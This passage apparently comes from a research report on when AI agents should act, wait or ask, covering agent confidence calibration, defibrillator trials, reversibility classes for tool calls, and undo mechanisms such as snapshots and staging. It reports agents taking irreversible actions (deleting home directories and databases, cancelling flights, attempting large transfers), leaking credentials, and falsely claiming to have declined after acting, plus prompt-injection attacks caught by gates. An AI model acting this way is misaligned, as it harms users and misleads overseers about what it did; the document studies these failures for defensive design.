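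Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, explains why this can happen, using the example of a doctor treating a hand that may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place. The doctor can either put it in a cast or do nothing. Adding the option of surgery, which makes sense only if the doctor is confident that the bone is out of place, never makes information less valuable. Adding gentle exercises can, because they are a reasonable choice when the doctor is unsure, so a small piece of evidence that would have tipped the doctor towards a cast may now change nothing. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that changing a decision problem makes every kind of information at least as valuable as before only if the new problem is equivalent to the old one plus a separate decision, with the two results added together. Letting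 the agent also decide about a second folder would meet that condition, but adding a cautious option for the first folder generally wouldn't.

A gentler action can partly substitute for a better model, and may be cheaper. An operator therefore shouldn't judge an intermediate action by how much of the model's information it uses.

Quarantine, like any undo, works only if people notice mistakes in time. If people don't notice that one in twenty of the needed files is missing until the 30 days are over, the average loss from quarantining a needed file rises from 5 to about 30. Quarantining the whole folder is then worth only about 595, while quarantining just the 900 near-certain files is worth about 796. The agent should therefore quarantine only those 900, so its decision again depends on the scores.

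Many tasks already have intermediate actions that a designer could use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into twelve classes by their consequences and how hard they are to undo. Drafting a document for a person and recommending a decision count as fully reversible, while moving funds and filing a regulatory report count as irreversible. An agent that is fairly sure a payment is due can therefore prepare it without sending it. The framework also includes tests of whole systems, because several agents acting together may be able to do things that none could do alone.

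### Evidence from implanted defibrillators

Medical researchers have used randomised trials to test what happens when a device acts less readily. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heartbeat and treats dangerously fast rhythms with a short burst of rapid pulses, called antitachycardia pacing, or a painful shock. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, doctors used to think that ICDs had to respond at fairly low heart rates and after short delays to prevent sudden death, even though this caused more unnecessary shocks.

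*Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (Moss et al., 2012) tested this in a trial called MADIT-RIT. The trial randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The patients were at risk of a dangerous arrhythmia but had not yet had one.

| Setting | When the device treats (beats per minute) | Patients with inappropriate treatment | Deaths |
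|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170–199 after 2.5 seconds; 200 or more after 1 second | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | 200 or more after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | 170–199 after 60 seconds; 200–249 after 12 seconds; 250 or more after 2.5 seconds | 5% | 4.3% |

The risk of death was 55% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one (95% confidence interval, 15% to 76%). It was 44% lower with the delayed setting, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.06). Only 71 patients died in the whole trial, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

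The devices also gave fewer treatments for genuine arrhythmias, and patients did no worse. The American College of Cardiology's summary of the results, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial* (2012), takes this as a sign that many of the slower arrhythmias end by themselves. In those cases the conventional device judged the rhythm correctly, but the patient didn't need the treatment.

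Why fewer patients died is less clear. Most of the inappropriate treatments the new settings prevented were pacing, so harm from shocks may not be the main explanation. The College's summary said pacing might also do harm, and called the results "hypothesis generating". *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, a later analysis of the same trial by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, still described the cause as incompletely evaluated. The finding that devices can safely wait is better supported, since several other randomised trials have also found less inappropriate treatment with higher cut-offs and longer delays. *Temporal trends in the primary prevention of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator selection* describes such settings as contemporary practice.

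In *AHA*, a news report on the MADIT-RIT trial, Stuart quotes an editorial in which the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff recommended "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". Wilkoff accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias. This is good advice for ICDs, but it applies to other systems only under similar conditions. A fast heartbeat often resolves within seconds, so a short wait provides a lot of information with little added risk. The trial's delayed setting also had a much shorter wait at the highest heart rates, where waiting is most dangerous. An AI agent that waits a minute before deleting a folder usually gains no information unless it uses the minute to check something. MADIT-RIT shows that designers can, in good faith, set a device to act too readily for years because they overestimate the danger of waiting, and that a randomised comparison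 can reveal the mistake.

MADIT-RIT changed only when the device acted. A later trial, APPRAISE ATP, tested an intermediate action. *Assessment of Antitachycardia Pacing in Primary Prevention Patients* (Schuger, Joung and colleagues, 2024) compared devices that tried one burst of pacing before a shock with devices that could only shock. Trying pacing first reduced the hazard of a first shock by 28%, but the total number of shocks did not differ significantly, at 12.3 per 100 patient-years with pacing and 14.9 without. The American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD* (2024) suggests this may be partly because pacing occasionally speeds up the arrhythmia, which can lead to a series of further shocks. A designer who adds a milder first step therefore needs to count the severe actions that follow it as well as those it prevents.

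## How far a model's stated confidence can be trusted

The thresholds worked out so far hold only if a system reporting 0.99 is right 99 times in 100. If it is right only 90 times in 100, a threshold of 0.99 lets through ten times as many wrong actions as the operator intended. The measured gap between stated confidence and accuracy in language-model agents is often much larger.

### Where the number comes from

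*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compares four ways to obtain an agent's confidence. The simplest is to prompt the model to state a probability along with each action. The second uses token probabilities, the probabilities the model gave to each word or word fragment as it wrote. The third runs the model several times on the same step and checks how far the answers agree, which multiplies the number of model calls in a long task. The fourth trains a separate predictor on past runs labelled as right or wrong. Many commercial models don't expose their token probabilities or internal states, so developers who build on them often have only stated confidence.

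A model's confidence figures can measure different things. A token probability is the chance that the model would write certain words, so a model that is highly confident a storage volume is unused may still split its probability among several ways of saying so. A stated confidence may refer to one step or to the whole task. Lin and colleagues prove that good calibration on steps doesn't guarantee it on tasks, because errors in different steps can be related, as they can be when the steps involve files in the same folder.

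### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width. For each bin, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose an agent makes 80 predictions at 0.9, of which 60 are right, and 20 at 0.6, of which 12 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12.

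A model that gives the same confidence score for every answer can have an ECE of zero, so most studies also report discrimination. They use the measure from the spam example, which they call AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. ECE also depends on how researchers bin the scores, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which method looks best.

### Coding agents that predict their own success

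Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether AI agents can predict their own success. They drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems that usually involve changing several files. Three models attempted the tasks, and for each, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It made one estimate before the work began, three during it, and one after seeing the finished patch. In another version, the agent was instructed to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate. The estimating agents could read the code but could not run it or its tests.

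| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the task | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

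Every average estimate in the table is far above the actual success rate, and the AUROC figures are not much above chance. Seeing the finished patch didn't help. Estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch raises the estimating agent's confidence.

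Claude's estimates of its chance of success fell during the work, both on runs that succeeded and on runs that failed. The average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its true success rate. The drop was 46 points on successful runs and 38 on failed ones. An operator who stopped runs whenever confidence dropped would have stopped those that were going to succeed at least as readily as those that were going to fail.

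Asking the agent to look for bugs reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For one small patch that failed, the ordinary reviewer had estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another function would still leave out the new field, and estimated 25%. The bug-hunting review was longer and cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

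For GPT, though, the new prompt lowered the estimates on good and bad patches almost equally, by 11 and 12 points. Kaddour and colleagues got a much better result, an ECE of 0.01, by rescaling the ordinary estimates to fit the outcomes. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on bad patches than on good ones, so the prompt may have added information, but this difference wasn't significant either.

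Rescaling calibrates the estimates but doesn't improve how well they separate good patches from bad ones. GPT's AUROC was only 0.58, so its rescaled estimates must mostly lie close to its overall success rate of 35%. An agent with those estimates would never reach a threshold of 0.99, so it would never act on its own. That is the right outcome for an agent that can't reliably tell which of its patches are good.

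Checking one model's prediction against another's offered little protection against error. Before the work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were right.

The finer comparisons are uncertain because there were only 100 tasks and Gemini succeeded on just 22, but the overall gap is too large to be chance. Newer models have since replaced all three. A stronger agent that still predicted 77% would be less overconfident because it succeeded more often, but that alone wouldn't help anyone pick out its failures.

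### Learning the estimate from past runs

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, predict an agent's success from its whole run instead of asking the agent. They calculate 48 statistics from the token probabilities, including how confidence changes between steps, how unstable it is within a step, and features of the first and last steps. A simple linear model, trained on past runs with known outcomes, converts these statistics into a probability of success.

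On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the predictor had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.656 for stated confidence. AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.614 to 0.644. The predictor had learned how rarely the agent succeeded, but not much about which answers were right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ECE fell from 0.454 to 0.102 and AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.706.

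The predictor's probabilities were not always reliable on new kinds of task. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on a multiple-choice benchmark and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, it ranked successes above failures as well as a predictor trained on the exam itself (AUROC 0.645), but its probabilities were far off (ECE 0.504). A predictor trained on seven varied benchmarks did better. On GAIA, a test of general assistants that was not in its training data, its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a predictor trained on GAIA. An operator who gives an agent a new kind of work should therefore check calibration again, even if the old scores were excellent.

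A confidence score based on an agent's whole run is available only after the run ends. It can still help a reviewer decide whether to accept a patch, but it can't prevent the agent from deleting a volume halfway through the run.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give a usable estimate at every step. The agent worked through household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld. With each action it stated a confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. Part of the training reward for each step was

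1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, this rewards the agent most for stating the true probability. If the true chance is 0.2, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, while stating 0.9 earns only 0.35.

Across four versions of the training, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. Much of this improvement came from a general drop in confidence, from an average of 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The scores also became somewhat better at identifying successes. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, between 56% and 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%.

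Training mainly taught the agent to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. Before training, its stated confidence was exactly 50% at the first step of every task in a 64-task check. Training did not make it better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same ALFWorld task, though it improved somewhat at this in a second environment. Such a score can help an operator decide which tasks to give an agent, but it is less useful for judging whether a particular command is a mistake.

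### Recognising when not to act

An agent also has to hold back when it has reason to doubt. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTABSTAIN* by observing what agents did rather than asking them for probabilities. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. In each pair, one task is safe to carry out, and the other has a single changed detail in the instruction, the data or the tools that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing parameter, two conflicting records or a verification tool that fails.

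An agent passes a pair of tasks only if it carries out the sound one and either explicitly refuses the other or asks for clarification about it. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average. For tasks that change something, the test checks the log of tool calls as well as the agent's final message.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the others. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at declining them.

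Under the threshold formula, a model should be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm, but the models were not. They correctly held back on 58.5% of the flawed tasks that involved changing something, and on 61.8% of those that only asked for information. In 74% of the failures on tasks where the warning sign appeared during the work, a tool had already shown the agent that sign.

In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then claimed to have declined. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The user would have lost the old reservation without getting a new one. GPT-5.1 showed post-hoc abstention in about one in ten of the flawed tasks that involved changing something. In another task, three models tried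 to send $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

These were simulations, and each model attempted each task once, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The flight example still shows why an agent has to check its confidence before it cancels anything. If it checks at the end of the task, it could correctly report that something is wrong, but it would already have cancelled the flight. An operator who wants to know whether the agent held back should read the log of its actions rather than its closing message.

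### Why errors gather at the top of the scale

A system may report high confidence because it has good evidence or because it missed a fact that should have lowered its confidence. Raising the confidence threshold for action filters out lower-confidence cases but not confident mistakes, which therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

Suppose an agent proposes deleting 10,000 storage volumes. It gives 6,000 of them a 0.7 chance of being unused, 3,000 a 0.95 chance and 1,000 a 0.999 chance. Its estimates for the first two groups are perfectly calibrated. In the 0.999 group, 900 volumes are ordinary cases, and one of those is in use. The other 100 belong to a team whose naming convention the agent has misread, and 49 of those are in use. The table shows what happens at three confidence thresholds for deletion.

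| Threshold | Volumes deleted | Error rate implied by the scores | Actual error rate | Share of errors due to the misread names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 19.5% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 4,000 | 3.8% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 98% |

Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the number of deletions by three-quarters but leaves the error rate at 5%, which is 50 times the rate the scores imply. In the earlier example with an undo, a correct deletion saved $1, a wrong one cost $101.98 on average, and the threshold was about 0.990. At the error rate the scores imply, the 1,000 deletions above that threshold would gain about $897, but at the 5% rate they lose about $4,149.

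Average calibration doesn't reveal the problem. The top group contains a tenth of the volumes and its gap is 0.049, so the agent's ECE is only 0.005, better than any result in the studies above. If the top group contained 1% of the volumes and all its judgments were wrong, it would add only 0.01 to the ECE.

The standard ten bins can hide the error completely, because everything from 0.9 to 1 goes into one bin. If 2,899 of the 3,000 volumes in the middle group were unused, rather than 2,850, that group's underconfidence would exactly cancel the top group's overconfidence. The ECE would be zero, even though the agent would still be wrong about one in 20 of the volumes it deleted.

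This effect comes from errors in the scores, not from selection itself. If a system were calibrated at every level, its predictions scored 0.999 would be right 99.9% of the time, and a high threshold would work as intended. The agents in these studies were far from calibrated. Kaddour and colleagues found that when Gemini predicted a near-100% chance of success, it succeeded only about 20% of the time, roughly its success rate on all tasks. Across all three models and all methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher. Hathidara found overconfidence in the highest bin even after training for calibration, and among the top 10% of steps, a higher score didn't reliably mean a higher chance of success. None of these studies could measure calibration above 0.99 precisely, because 100 tasks are far too few to distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

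### Using scores as a ranking

Scores that are useless as probabilities can still show which actions are safer. If an operator acts on the highest-scoring tenth of proposals, only the order of the scores matters. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that any rescaling that preserves this order leaves accuracy on the selected cases unchanged. But if the system uses a fixed threshold, *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out that recalibrating the scores can greatly change what it does, even though the ranking is the same. An operator who recalibrates a model therefore has to review every threshold that uses its scores.

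In Hathidara's results, the success rate among the most confident early steps was 56% to 66%, about three times the rate for all attempts. Such a ranking helps decide which tasks an agent should attempt first, or which ones a person should look at, but it justifies very little irreversible action. By the threshold formula, a 66% chance of being right is enough to justify acting only if a wrong action loses less than about twice what a right one gains.

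Matsnev similarly concludes that stated confidence can help to rank runs, but that operators shouldn't read it as a probability without recalibrating it. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five of the study's benchmarks, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. Yet when Matsnev combined the model's step-by-step confidence into a score for each run, the AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.88 on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

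Part of that success reflected run length more than confidence, because failed runs tended to be longer and combining more steps produced a lower score. On WebShop, a score based only on the number of steps reached an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.84. On ALFWorld, it beat the confidence scores for all three prompting methods in the study. The final run length isn't available when an agent is deciding at step three whether to delete something, so this part of the ranking is no help at that point. Before relying on a ranking, an operator should compare it with a simple baseline such as run length, using only information available at the moment of action.

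An operator can collect past proposals with known outcomes, sort them by score, and measure how often those in the top band were right. That rate then replaces the agent's own number as p in the threshold formula. In the storage example, the rate would be 0.95 for the top 1,000 volumes, below the required 0.990, so the agent should not delete them without asking.

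## What makes an action reversible, and how systems add undo

The 0.990 threshold for deleting a storage volume was based on the assumption that someone catches and reverses 99% of wrong deletions. Whether an operator can do that depends on what the system saved beforehand, who can restore it, and how soon someone notices the mistake.

### Conditions for a true reversal

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, someone has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In practice, someone also has to notice the mistake within the undo window.

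A sent message can't be undone once the recipient has read it, and a correction only compensates for it. A payer can't reverse a settled payment alone. They know exactly how much was in the account before, but they have no authority to take the money back from someone else's account, so they need the recipient or a bank to cooperate. The leak of a password or API key can't be undone because an outsider has seen it. The owner can replace the password or key so that the old one stops working, but an intruder keeps whatever they copied in the meantime.

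Mistakes with ordinary files can also be permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where recoverability was known, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks caused permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. In the reports that covered when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did, typically because the agent had silently leaked credentials. The agents rarely alerted users, and in 68% of the reports with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People are more likely to post about serious losses, so these figures don't show how often agents' mistakes are permanent.

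If an operator noticed 83% of wrong volume deletions in time and every restoration worked, the threshold in the storage example would be about 0.9994, which allows about one wrong deletion in 1,700.

Harm can remain even after a successful restoration. Lifting a suspension may take minutes, while recovering from it may take hours, as in a case described in the section on account bans.

### Five classes of reversibility

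In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It sorts tool calls into five classes by what it would take to recover from them.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Act alone | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a recorded state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 |
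| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access and credentials | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible, as after a disclosure or the destruction of unique data | Never act alone | 115 |

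The class of a call can depend on its arguments and on the system around it. An edit to a private file can count as R1 if the system confirms beforehand that it has saved a copy. If the copy fails, the call returns to its original class. No backup can lower the class of a disclosure. An unknown tool starts in R4. The classes don't measure severity, since even a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

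MCP already lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or "open-world", meaning that it interacts with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi could convert these labels into classes for 481 tools. The classes differed from those in their own registry for 118 tools, about a quarter. The labels were stricter than the registry in 85 cases and more lenient in 33. For 20 tools, an operator who relied on the labels would have skipped an approval that the registry requires. Developers had labeled ten of these tools read-only, although the registry put them in R4. The labels also cannot express compensation, so they never placed a tool in R2.

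The registry is provisional, so these differences don't show which side is right. In Sufi's review of a sample of tools, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry's. Sufi kept 28 of the 34 sampled R0 tools and 30 of the 34 R4 tools in their classes, but only one of the 31 R1 tools. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overstates disagreement across the registry. Weighting each class by its size gives a match rate of about 74%.

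The review wasn't an independent check either, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. At least one proposal wrongly put a browser search tool in R0, even though the tool has an option to write its output to a file. Still, the disagreement over R1 matters for automation, because the suggested policy lets an agent make R1 changes without asking. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to classes where the agent would need approval or a budget.

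### When undo destroys later work

Restoring a saved copy can erase changes that someone else has made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files. After an agent's edit and a later, legitimate edit, a program tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later edit in all eight trials. A more cautious program, which restored the file only if nothing had changed since the agent's edit, preserved the later edit but left the agent's mistake in place.

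A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, did better. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's edit and kept the other. When they were on the same line, it left the file for a person to resolve.

In Git, a version-control system, a standard undo command removes the most recent commit, or saved set of changes, from a branch. After a contributor added a commit on top of the agent's, the command removed the contributor's commit instead of the agent's, though the contributor's file stayed on disk.

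In a database test, undoing an agent's creation of a table by dropping the table also erased a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so comparing the two states would have found nothing wrong. A test of an undo therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives.

Reversibility can also vary between programs that offer the same action. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text from a rich-text editor. Waghmare and Sufi chose these scenarios to test particular claims about recovery, so the results show how undo can fail but not how often it does.

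### Approval requests

Sorting actions more finely could reduce approval requests by letting agents make restorable changes on their own. Waghmare and Sufi tested for this effect by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated office and customer-service tasks. They compared how often their gate would have required approval with how often a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have. Their gate also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the gate classifies a later attempt to send something to an unapproved destination as R4.

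The gate did not reduce approval requests. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have triggered 1,904, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule.

In 29 runs, an attacker's planted instructions succeeded and the researchers could identify the call responsible. The gate would have stopped that call in every run, while the simple rule would have stopped it in 18. All 11 extra catches depended on treating web requests as a possible way to leak data. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web requests as ordinary reading, the gate also caught only 18. A rule that asked only about high-severity actions would have asked 1,087 times but caught only nine of the 29 attacks.

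Classifying actions more finely does little to reduce the number of requests, probably because few changes are exactly restorable. In the registry, only 31 of the 203 tools outside R0 are in R1. Adding simulated backups to the replay reduced requests only from 1,904 to 1,903, because just 15 of the 59 recorded additions to files qualified for a backup, and only one of those 15 was in a run without an attack. An operator who wants fewer requests probably has to make more actions restorable.

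### Searching for a way back

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, worked on related problems earlier. As Waghmare and Sufi recount, Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained agents to reset themselves, which helped them avoid states they couldn't reliably leave. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) penalised agents for cutting off states they could otherwise have reached.

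*POLAR* applies a similar idea to tool calls by checking whether each call can be undone before it runs. Someone who knows the domain first writes down how to undo each tool's effects. An exact inverse scores close to 1. A compensation scores less, depending on what it leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee. An effect that reaches outsiders or permanently uses up a resource scores 0. For each call, a program searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would undo it and checks some of their conditions against the current data. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.80.

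*POLAR* tested six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task score improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On the airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1, but the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. On the retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers can legitimately request.

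Even the airline gains may not come from the search. In a separate test with one model, the researchers removed every undo route the gate could use on airline tasks, so it refused almost every change. The model gained 0.087 points with this version of the gate and 0.080 with the full version. The task score also doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

*POLAR* has a more basic weakness as a decision rule, because it blocks actions that are hard to undo no matter how likely they are to be right. The threshold formula instead requires more confidence for actions that are harder to undo, and a customer's clear request for a return can provide that confidence. The 0.80 also comes from weights assigned by the person who wrote the entries. It isn't a measured chance of recovery, and the program never tries out the undo sequence.

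*Revisable by Design* deals with undoing an agent's actions when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. It sorts actions into those that change nothing, those that can be reversed exactly, those that can only be compensated for, and those that are irreversible. When new instructions arrive, its algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them. From that point on, it reverses or compensates for what it can and replans the rest. In one run, the agent had already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. The agent kept eight steps of searching and drafting, compensated for the proposal, and replanned the remaining steps.

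In tests with DeepSeek-V3, this method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for undoing everything and starting again. A language model scored the results similarly, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. Carrying on under the new instructions without undoing anything scored 2.78. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the method kept only 0.03 points of its advantage over carrying on. The tools were simulated and their classes were already assigned, so the experiment couldn't show whether real services would accept the undo steps.

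The three schemes disagree about sent emails. *Revisable by Design* counts a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put a message to outsiders in R4, and *POLAR* gives it a score of 0. The schemes differ on whether a correction is good enough, which depends on the message. A correction largely repairs a wrong meeting time, but it can't make a leaked medical record private again.

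### Adding undo to a system

Few agent systems can undo much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for reversing outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

The most familiar method is a snapshot, a saved copy of the state that the system can return to. How well it works depends on what the copy includes. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used 15 trials to test ways of recovering from an agent's failed steps. Restoring files with Git left a median of 73 file differences, because Git leaves untracked files in place, and none of the tasks could resume. Deleting the untracked files as well let 12 of the 15 tasks resume. The other three failed because Git had not restored the file permissions.

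An agent's own log of changes can have similar gaps. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) logs every file change it makes through its own tools, but not changes made by shell commands, so the developers added snapshots. The system in *Returning to Development States* (2026) saves the whole machine, including installed packages and running services.

No snapshot can reverse effects outside the system it copies. *ChronoMem* (2026), for example, can return an agent's long-term memory to an earlier version but does not undo what the agent did to outside services. An agent restored to a point before it made a payment may pay again, because its memory no longer includes the first payment.

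Delayed deletion keeps data for a while after a deletion request, as Railway now does for storage volumes. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, hides a deleted file from the agent but keeps the original until the user approves the deletion. A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. Even then, it may not prevent an outage, since a live service can fail as soon as it loses access to its data.

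YoloFS also stages every other file change. The agent sees what looks like the real disk, but its changes go to a separate area. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files that changed and can return to the state before the command. Only the user can apply the changes to the real disk.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Code 11 routine tasks in which a command had hidden destructive effects, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent failed to prevent the damage in ten of them. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the other three, in one case treating the deletion of a source folder as a normal part of deployment. The user could still reject these changes.

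On 112 ordinary file tasks, YoloFS cut the average number of times the agent had to stop for the user from 0.9 to 0.4, with about the same success rate. It made most changes restorable, so the agent had less to ask about. The count leaves out the final review, where a hurried user could approve everything. Staging also can't undo a read. If a program reads a private key and sends it to an attacker, discarding the file changes doesn't help, so YoloFS can block access to sensitive files or ask the user first.

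Transactions extend staging to messages and other outside actions. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, holds an agent's outgoing actions while the agent works, then checks them together with the file changes and either releases or cancels them. In 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent carried out the harmful action every time. Adaptations of existing defences prevented it in 14 workflows, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The same team designed both the workflows and the system, so the result doesn't show how Cordon would handle risks the team hadn't thought of.

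Some actions can't wait for the end of a task, because later steps depend on them. A travel agent may need a confirmed flight before booking a hotel. If the hotel booking then fails, the system can compensate by canceling the flight. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the two methods. It holds irreversible actions until the transaction is final, and tries to compensate for reversible ones if the transaction fails. This works only if someone has classified the actions correctly, which Sufi's review suggests is difficult.

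Compensation cannot recover a cancellation fee, and each action needs a suitable compensating step. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find these steps, because the model may get them wrong.

A dry run tries an action on a copy or simulation first. In *Gecko* (2026), an agent practises its tool calls on simulated tools and gets feedback on the results. If an attempt fails, the next one starts from the same simulated state, so earlier mistakes don't carry over. The agent then does the task with the real tools and is instructed to check any simulated or outdated values. A dry run can prevent a mistake but can't undo one after the real call has run. It also misses any effect that the simulation leaves out, and its result can go out of date. For example, a storage volume that was unused during the dry run may be in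 use ten minutes later.

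## Software agents with shell, file and credential access

Snapshots, staging and delayed deletion protect data only if the agent's actions pass through them. An agent with a shell and stored credentials can often reach the same data by another route, where its actions can't be undone. At PocketOS, for example, an agent deleted a database through Railway's API, which lacked the 48-hour delay that applied to deletions made in the dashboard.

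### Why a shell is a coarse channel

A shell runs commands with all the permissions of the user who started it. A developer who gives an agent a shell so that it can read a log file has usually also made it able to delete the user's files.

A harmless command can differ from a disastrous one by a few characters. Docker, which makes tools for isolating programs, describes a case in which Claude ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` during routine maintenance. The first three items are project folders, but the last is the developer's home directory, so the command also deleted their documents, family photos and saved passwords. Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the home directory for a temporary backup.

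The computer can't catch such a mistake by itself, because a command doesn't include the reason for it. The same is true of a request to an online service. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's API treated the PocketOS deletion exactly as it would have treated a request from a deployment script. A valid token proves that the caller holds it, but doesn't show what task the caller is working on or whether anyone asked for the deletion.

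Even the full text of a command may not show what it will do. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gives the example of `python script.py`, whose safety depends on what is in the file. Cursor's automated reviewer can therefore open files before deciding whether to allow a command. A command can also change on its way to the program that runs it. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user report about OpenAI's coding agent, describes a case in which the agent tried to delete a small temporary folder and apparently deleted the whole workspace. The command had passed through two shells, and the report's most plausible explanation is that one of them lost or misread the folder's name, which would mean the error occurred after the agent had chosen the right target.

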